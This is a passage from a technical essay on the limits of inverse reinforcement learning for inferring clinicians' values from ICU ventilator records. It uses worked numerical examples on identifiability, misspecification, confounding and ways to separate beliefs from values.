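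An upper limit on D has to come from risks that she accepts. If she removes the ventilator early in patients whose added risk is only 0.1 percentage points, D is at most 2,000. But when clinicians consistently avoid a catastrophe, the records contain no accepted risks, so their decisions give only a lower limit on its weight. This is a problem for designers because catastrophes are the outcomes they most need a number for.

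Ng and Russell (2000) recognized the general problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They described all the reward functions under which an observed policy is optimal and found that there are usually a great many, including a constant reward, which makes every treatment equally good. To choose among them, they suggested picking the reward function that most clearly separates the observed policy from the alternatives. For the clinician who always waits, waiting is better by 0.005D − 2 points. This margin grows with D, so the rule would pick the largest D that the analyst allows.

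### When choices vary

Real clinicians do not always make the same choice for similar patients. A common model describes this variation with the log-odds of waiting rather than removing the ventilator early:

log-odds of waiting = α(D × added risk − 2)

As in Bayesian IRL, α measures how consistently clinicians choose the better option. Suppose they choose to wait for 73 percent of patients, so the log-odds of waiting are 1.0. Every row in this table fits that figure exactly.

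| α | D |
|---|---|
| 10 | 420 |
| 1 | 600 |
| 0.75 | 667 |
| 0.1 | 2,400 |

The clinicians could be very consistent and just above the break-even point of 400, or they could be erratic and care far more about death. One kind of patient cannot separate these explanations, but two kinds can. Suppose the same clinicians also treat higher-risk patients, for whom early removal adds 1.0 percentage point to the risk of death, and wait with 97 percent of them. The log-odds for this group are 3.5, so

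α(0.005D − 2) = 1.0

α(0.010D − 2) = 3.5

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives αD = 500. It follows that α is 0.75 and D is 667.

A few decisions can change this estimate substantially. With 100 patients in each group, clinicians would wait with about 73 of the lower-risk patients and 97 of the higher-risk ones. If they happened to wait with 99 of the higher-risk patients, the estimate of D would fall to about 550. If they waited with 93, it would rise to about 1,070. Surprisingly, waiting less often implies a greater concern about death. This is because the model treats a weak response to risk as inconsistency, and if a clinician is less consistent, it takes a larger D to explain why she usually waits with the lower-risk patients.

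Even allowing for inconsistency, there is no upper limit on D when clinicians always avoid the risk. If clinicians waited with 100 lower-risk patients in a row, an analyst could be 95 percent confident that they choose early removal less than 3 percent of the time. D would then have to be at least 470 if α is 10, 1,100 if α is 1, and 7,400 if α is 0.1, but it could be much larger in each case.

### Values and beliefs about risk

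Even with two kinds of patients and unlimited data, decisions alone cannot separate D from what clinicians believe about risk. D appears in the model only when multiplied by the added risk, and clinicians act on the risk they believe in. Suppose one clinician has a D of 667 and believes the records, while another has a D of 333 and believes early removal is twice as dangerous as the records show. For lower-risk patients, the first multiplies 667 by 0.5 percent and the second multiplies 333 by 1.0 percent, so both get about 3.33 points. Their products also match at every other level of risk, so they make the same decisions.

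The difference matters for treatment. If D is 667 and the records are right, waiting is the better choice for lower-risk patients, because it avoids an expected loss of 3.33 points and loses only 2. If D is 333 and the clinician overestimates the risk, waiting still loses 2 points but avoids an expected loss of only 1.67, so by her own values she should remove the ventilator early. A policy trained with the inferred D of 667 would repeat her mistake and wait, because that D reflects her overestimate of the risk as well as her values.

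The clinician could also be right about the risk and the records wrong, perhaps because of confounding. A D of 667 would then lead to sensible decisions until someone corrected the records. The policy would then multiply the true risk by a D that already made up for the error, so it would give death twice the weight she does.

### One policy, many rewards

The ventilator example has only two options and two outcomes. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out what decisions reveal in a general task with many states and treatments. They assume that the decision-maker maximizes the total reward plus a bonus for varied choices. The size of the bonus, λ, corresponds to 1/α. They also assume that the analyst knows λ, the discount factor, the transition probabilities and the exact policy.

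Even with all this knowledge, the reward remains open. The analyst can assign any value v to each state, and there is then exactly one reward function that produces both those values and the observed policy π:

reward(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × (expected v in the next state)

With the AI Clinician's 750 states and 25 treatments, a reward function of this kind has 18,750 values, one for each pair of state and treatment. The policy supplies only 18,000 independent probabilities, because the 25 probabilities in each state must add up to 1. This leaves 750 degrees of freedom in the reward function undetermined. Potential-based shaping is one way to change the reward without changing the policy, so IRL cannot detect whether clinicians' rewards include a shaping term.

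The underlying difficulty is that a doctor may choose a treatment for its own sake or for what comes later. In an invented example, a doctor makes the last decision of a patient's stay. A vasopressor raises the chance of normal blood pressure from 50 to 90 percent, and the doctor gives it 88 percent of the time. The log-odds of giving it are 2, so with λ set to 1, the reward for giving the drug plus 0.4 times the value of normal pressure must equal 2 points. The last column applies the same rewards to a hospital where the drug raises the chance only to 70 percent.

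| Value of normal pressure | Reward for giving the drug itself | Use if the drug raises the chance to 90% | Use if it raises the chance to 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +2 | 88% | 88% |
| 5 | 0 | 88% | 73% |
| 10 | −2 | 88% | 50% |

Records from the other hospital can distinguish a doctor who likes giving the drug from one who dislikes it but cares a great deal about blood pressure, even though records from the original hospital cannot. Cao and colleagues prove more generally that if two decision-makers have the same reward function but face sufficiently different transition probabilities or discount factors, their decisions identify that function up to a constant. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) builds on this idea.

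The two settings can also be too similar to identify the reward. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) expresses the condition in terms of potentials. The original reward is not identifiable if adding one potential in the first setting and another in the second can produce the same new reward function. Cao and colleagues note that when the settings differ enough in principle but only slightly, small errors in the estimated policies or transition probabilities can cause large errors in the inferred reward.

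Two real hospitals would rarely satisfy all the conditions. Their patients and equipment may differ, which is useful, but their clinicians' values may differ too. If no single reward function fits both hospitals, the analyst at least learns that an assumption has failed. The remaining constant is harmless only if it applies to every step, including those after discharge or death. If a point is added to each step only until the stay ends, it rewards longer stays.

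Cao and colleagues also consider tasks that end after a fixed number of steps. A single decision-maker can then be enough to reveal the reward, because her choices change as the end approaches. This works only if the reward for each step stays the same over time, her actions can move patients through the states in sufficiently varied ways, and the analyst already knows the terminal reward. In intensive care, the terminal reward is usually the value of survival or death, which is what the analyst wanted to find out.

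### Clinicians who are not rational

These results assume that people are nearly rational, apart from random variation. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They model a person as a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into a policy and includes the person's biases. For any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy.

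The clinician who always waits could be rational, with a D of 667, or she could be following a habit unrelated to D. She could also want her patients to die and to spend longer on ventilators, but always choose the option that serves those wishes worst. All three explanations predict the same decisions in every patient. Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows the policy perfectly, so more data would not help. Observing the clinician in other settings need not help either, because she could be irrational there too.

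Choosing the simplest account does not reliably rule out the strange ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward function and the planner. By this measure, an account whose planner ignores the reward can be about as simple as the simplest account that fits the policy. Reversing both the reward and the planner adds almost nothing to the program's length. These results hold for programming languages in which such operations are short, which seems a mild condition. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, from qualitative arguments, that a realistic account of human values and biases is more complex than the strange ones.

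They conclude that an analyst needs "normative assumptions" about what people value or what counts as rational, which observation alone cannot provide. Some are easy to accept, such as the assumption that clinicians do not want their patients to die. The assumption that clinicians are rational is harder to accept. Suppose a clinician waits more often for a few months after one of her patients dies following early removal. She may have learned something about the risk, she may be overreacting, or the death may have changed how much she is willing to trade for safety. An analyst who assumes that she is rational has already favored some of these explanations over others.

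### When the model of behavior is wrong

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask how wrong a model of behavior can be before it leads to faulty conclusions. Their stricter standard requires the inferred reward to rank all policies in the same order as the true reward. Their weaker standard requires only that both rewards have the same best policies.

| Model of behavior | Errors tolerated under the strict standard | Errors tolerated under the weaker standard |
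|---|---|---|
| People always choose optimally | None, and even a correct model fails | None |
| Better options are more likely (the Boltzmann model, used in Bayesian IRL) | A wrong α | Any error, as long as the best option is the most common choice in every state |
| People maximize reward plus a bonus for unpredictability | A wrong weight on the bonus | Harder to describe simply |

The Boltzmann model's tolerance under the weaker standard is less useful for medicine than it looks. If clinicians' most common choice is always the best option, then the best policy for the inferred reward, in the same setting, is to copy that choice. In the ventilator example, the guarantee means only that waiting is the better choice, so we learn that D is above 400 but not by how much.

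None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities under either standard, except in trivial cases. For example, the clinician who overestimates the danger of early removal acts on different transition probabilities from the analyst's. To see the effect of a wrong discount factor, suppose that deaths occur 15 days, or 90 four-hour steps, after the decision. If the clinician has a D of 667 and does not discount, an analyst who assumes a discount factor of 0.99 would infer a D of about 1,650, ignoring the slight discount on the ventilator days themselves. This does no harm in these patients, because discounting brings the penalty back down to 667. But in patients who die within a day, the penalty would still be about 1,550, more than twice what the clinician intended.

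Skalse and Abate require the inferred reward to give exactly the same best policies or policy ranking as the true reward, and they expect small errors in these quantities to matter less. They also suggest that the discount factor stops mattering if the reward is attached to a single transition, such as leaving the hospital alive. This is not always true when outcomes are random, because discounting can favor a treatment with shorter stays over one that more patients survive, as in the earlier survival example. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) extends the analysis to a much wider class of models and argues that no realistic model of human behavior will be completely free of such errors.

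### What hospital records leave out

#### Information that only the clinician had

Clinicians see things that the record may not contain, such as how tired a patient looks. Suppose half of the lower-risk patients look well, and early removal adds 0.1 percentage points to their risk. The other half look tired, and early removal adds 0.9 points. A clinician with any D between 222 and 2,000 would remove the ventilator early in the patients who look well and wait with the others. An analyst who knows only the average added risk of 0.5 points would see her wait half the time and conclude that D is exactly 400.

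The analyst also has to estimate the added risk from the same records, which can make the result absurd.

| Patients | Risk of death if the clinician waits | Risk of death after early removal |
|---|---|---|
| Look well | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Look tired | 1.4% | 2.3% |
| Average | 1.0% | 1.5% |

In the records, the clinician removes the ventilator early only from patients who look well, 0.7 percent of whom die, and waits only with patients who look tired, 1.4 percent of whom die. Early removal therefore appears to reduce both deaths and days on the ventilator. The only penalty for death, D, that explains why the clinician waits half the time is −286, and a negative penalty is a bonus for death.

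Riachi and colleagues warn of a similar effect when skilled clinicians take on difficult cases. The poor outcomes and high costs of these cases can distort the inferred reward even if the clinicians did everything right.

#### Protocols and shortages

When a protocol keeps every patient on the ventilator until the morning breathing trial, we can't infer even the lower bound of 400, because a clinician who "waits" overnight has made no decision. Skalse and Abate cite Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) on this kind of error, in which an analyst is wrong about the options people had.

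Other pressures make one choice more likely without dictating it. Suppose a staff shortage makes early removal inconvenient and adds 0.5 to the log-odds of waiting for every patient. The log-odds of 1.0 and 3.5 from the earlier calculation would then imply an α of 1 and a D of 500 instead of 667. Decisions about higher-risk patients for whom early removal saves four days could distinguish the two explanations. Clinicians would wait with 88 percent of these patients if D were 667 and there were no shortage, but with 82 percent if D were 500 and there were a shortage.

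A shortage of beds has the opposite effect. If clinicians count each ventilator day as 2 points because another patient needs the bed, the same two log-odds imply a D of 1,333. An analyst who did not know the unit was full would infer 667 and underestimate how much the clinicians care about death. Yu and colleagues suspected that bed shortages had affected their data, but their reward has no term for how full the unit was.

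#### Clinicians who disagree

Combining several clinicians' records can hide what each of them values. Suppose half of the clinicians in a unit have a D of 150 and the rest have a D of 2,000, and each always chooses the option that is better under their own D. Those with a D of 150 remove the ventilator early in both lower-risk and higher-risk patients, while those with a D of 2,000 always wait. If both groups see similar patients, the combined records show waiting half the time at either level of risk. The only α that fits both figures is zero, so the analyst would conclude that the clinicians choose at random, even though none of them does.

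Riachi and colleagues suggest inferring such differences. A clinician who treats early may prefer prevention, and one who orders many tests may be willing to spend more to avoid risk. This requires records that show who made each decision. Bovenzi and colleagues note that clinicians also differ in training, experience and available resources, so a difference in decisions may not reflect a difference in priorities.

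#### Cohorts without deaths

In the ventilator example, excluding patients who died, as Yu and colleagues did, would make the added risk zero for everyone left in the data. D would drop out of the model, and the log-odds of waiting would be −2α. Clinicians who wait 73 percent of the time would then have an α of −0.5, which would mean they usually prefer the worse option.

Another reason researchers may drop patients with bad outcomes is to keep a policy from learning from poor care. Riachi and colleagues call this approach naive, because it removes many of the states a policy needs to learn about and may leave mostly milder cases. It also removes patients who were harmed after clinicians accepted a risk, and these cases are part of the evidence for an upper limit on D.

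When terms in the reward are correlated, their weights are hard to infer even from complete data. Yu and colleagues' inferred weights matched doctors' choices almost exactly as often as equal weights did. Riachi and colleagues suggest that this may be because failed attempts to remove the ventilator both disturb vital signs and prolong ventilation, in which case many different weights would favor the same actions.

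### How assumptions narrow the range

Defenders of IRL can reply that the theorems allow rewards that no one would propose for a hospital. If the reward is a weighted sum of deaths and ventilator days, the 750 free numbers disappear and D is the only unknown weight. Skalse and Abate confirm that their negative results may not hold for a restricted set of rewards, because the restriction may rule out the alternatives that caused the problem.

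Variation between patients also helps, because a hospital treats people at many levels of risk and clinicians do accept small risks. If they usually remove the ventilator early when the added risk is 0.1 percentage points and usually wait when it is 0.4, then D lies between 500 and 2,000. That range is wide, but it is enough to settle any decision that would change only at a D outside it, such as 400 or 3,000.

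A prior can narrow the range further, but only where the decisions carry information. Suppose D values of 500, 5,000 and 50,000 initially seem equally plausible, α is 0.75, and clinicians wait with ten lower-risk patients in a row. The probability of 500 falls from 33 percent to less than 1 percent. The other two values each end up at about 50 percent and would remain equally plausible after ten thousand more such patients, so any preference between them has to come from the prior.

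How much the remaining uncertainty matters depends on what the reward is for. A researcher who only wants to imitate clinicians in the same hospital can use any reward that reproduces their decisions. Cao and colleagues point out that predicting what people will do in a changed environment requires the specific reward they act on. Improving on clinicians' decisions, for example by correcting their estimates of risk, also requires that specific reward. Riachi and colleagues expect a better policy to stay fairly close to current practice for safety reasons, so its reward should be close to the clinicians' own, and IRL may provide a useful starting point.

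None of these assumptions separates clinicians' values from their beliefs. Even with a weighted sum, a wide range of patients and a sensible prior on α, a clinician with a D of 333 and a doubled estimate of risk still looks like one with a D of 667. Separating values from beliefs requires information about what clinicians believe or how accurate their judgments are.

### How economists separate skill from preference

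Economists face the same problem when they study why doctors or judges treat similar cases differently. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2022), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, studied radiologists in American veterans' hospitals who read chest X-rays for pneumonia. Some diagnosed it much more often than others. The difference could reflect preferences, if some worried more about missing a case, or skill, if some were worse at recognizing one.

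A worked example shows how outcomes help. Three radiologists each read the X-rays of 1,000 similar patients, 50 of whom have pneumonia.

| Radiologist | Diagnoses | Correct diagnoses | Missed cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 40 | 10 |
| B | 100 | 45 | 5 |
| C | 100 | 35 | 15 |

B and C make the same number of diagnoses, so IRL based only on those totals would infer the same values for both. But B has more false alarms than A and misses fewer cases, which suggests that B cares more about avoiding misses. C has more false alarms than A and also misses more cases. A different preference between the two kinds of error can't explain that, so C must be less skilled than A.

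In the real data, radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia more often also tended to miss more cases. Chan and colleagues estimated that differences in skill explained 39 percent of the variation in diagnoses. They found that radiologists considered a missed case worse than a false alarm. Less skilled radiologists therefore had good reason to diagnose pneumonia more often, because they were less sure which patients were healthy. An analyst who assumed equal skill would have mistaken this caution for a difference in values.

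The method depends on radiologists receiving similar patients, which was plausible given how the hospitals assigned X-rays, and on later diagnoses revealing the cases that radiologists missed. A similar study of ventilators would compare clinicians who receive patients according to a duty schedule. A clinician who waits more often may place a higher value on survival if fewer of her patients die, or may be worse at judging who is ready if just as many die. Because deaths are rare, such a study would have to compare large groups of clinicians rather than individuals.

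Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, asks when no reasonable preferences could explain a set of decisions. To use the method, the analyst must name at least one characteristic that affects the risk but not how good or bad each outcome is. The analyst also needs limits on the outcomes missing from the data, such as what detained defendants would have done if released. Nearly random assignment of cases to judges can provide those limits. Rambachan estimated that at least 20 percent of the New York City judges studied made systematic mistakes in predicting which defendants would commit misconduct before trial.

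Cough strength might be such a characteristic for ventilators, since a weak cough makes early removal more dangerous but does not make death any better or worse. Suppose a clinician waits with patients whose added risk from early removal is 0.3 percentage points, but removes the ventilator early in otherwise similar patients whose added risk is 0.8 points. The first choice requires a D of at least 667 and the second a D of at most 250. No value fits both, so if the analyst's estimates are right, she must be misjudging how cough strength affects the risk.

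This test detects mistakes about which patients are at higher risk, but it would miss a clinician who overestimates every risk by a factor of two, because her choices would still fit a single D.

### A study that could separate beliefs from values

The simplest remedy is to ask clinicians, before each decision, to estimate the risk of death with and without early removal. The analyst would then use these estimates in place of the risks from the records. For a clinician who consistently estimates the risk at twice its value in the records, the same decisions would give a D of 333. Her estimates could be inaccurate or could be rationalizations of a choice she had already made, so the study should not rely on them alone.

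Researchers could also give clinicians written cases that state the risks. Each case would randomly vary the added risk, the number of ventilator days saved and whether another patient needs the bed. The analysis would allow for a general tendency to wait:

log-odds of waiting = αD × added risk − α × days saved + habit

Because risk and days vary separately, researchers can estimate how strongly clinicians respond to each. Dividing the response to risk by the response to days gives D, whatever α and the habit term are. Some cases would need added risks small enough for clinicians to accept, since cases in which everyone waits give only a lower bound on D. The study should estimate D separately for each clinician or allow it to vary among them, so that disagreement between clinicians does not look like inconsistency.

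Researchers could compare these answers with the same clinicians' real decisions. If the written cases imply a D of 333 and decisions on the ward imply 667, clinicians may be acting on a risk twice as high as the one in the records. They may also behave differently when a real patient could die. An experiment on the ward could help distinguish these explanations by showing clinicians the best available estimate of the patient's added risk for a random half of decisions. If they had been doubling the risk and believed the new estimate, they would wait with 44 percent of lower-risk patients instead of 73 percent. If their D were 667 and they already had the risk right, their decisions would not change.

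This experiment would need only about 40 decisions per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a change from 73 to 44 percent, although it would need more if each clinician made several of the decisions. The rarity of death is not an obstacle to measuring what clinicians choose, but it does make it harder to produce the risk estimate they see. If that estimate came from confounded records, a clinician might be right to ignore it, so researchers should ask clinicians who don't change their decisions whether they believed the estimate.
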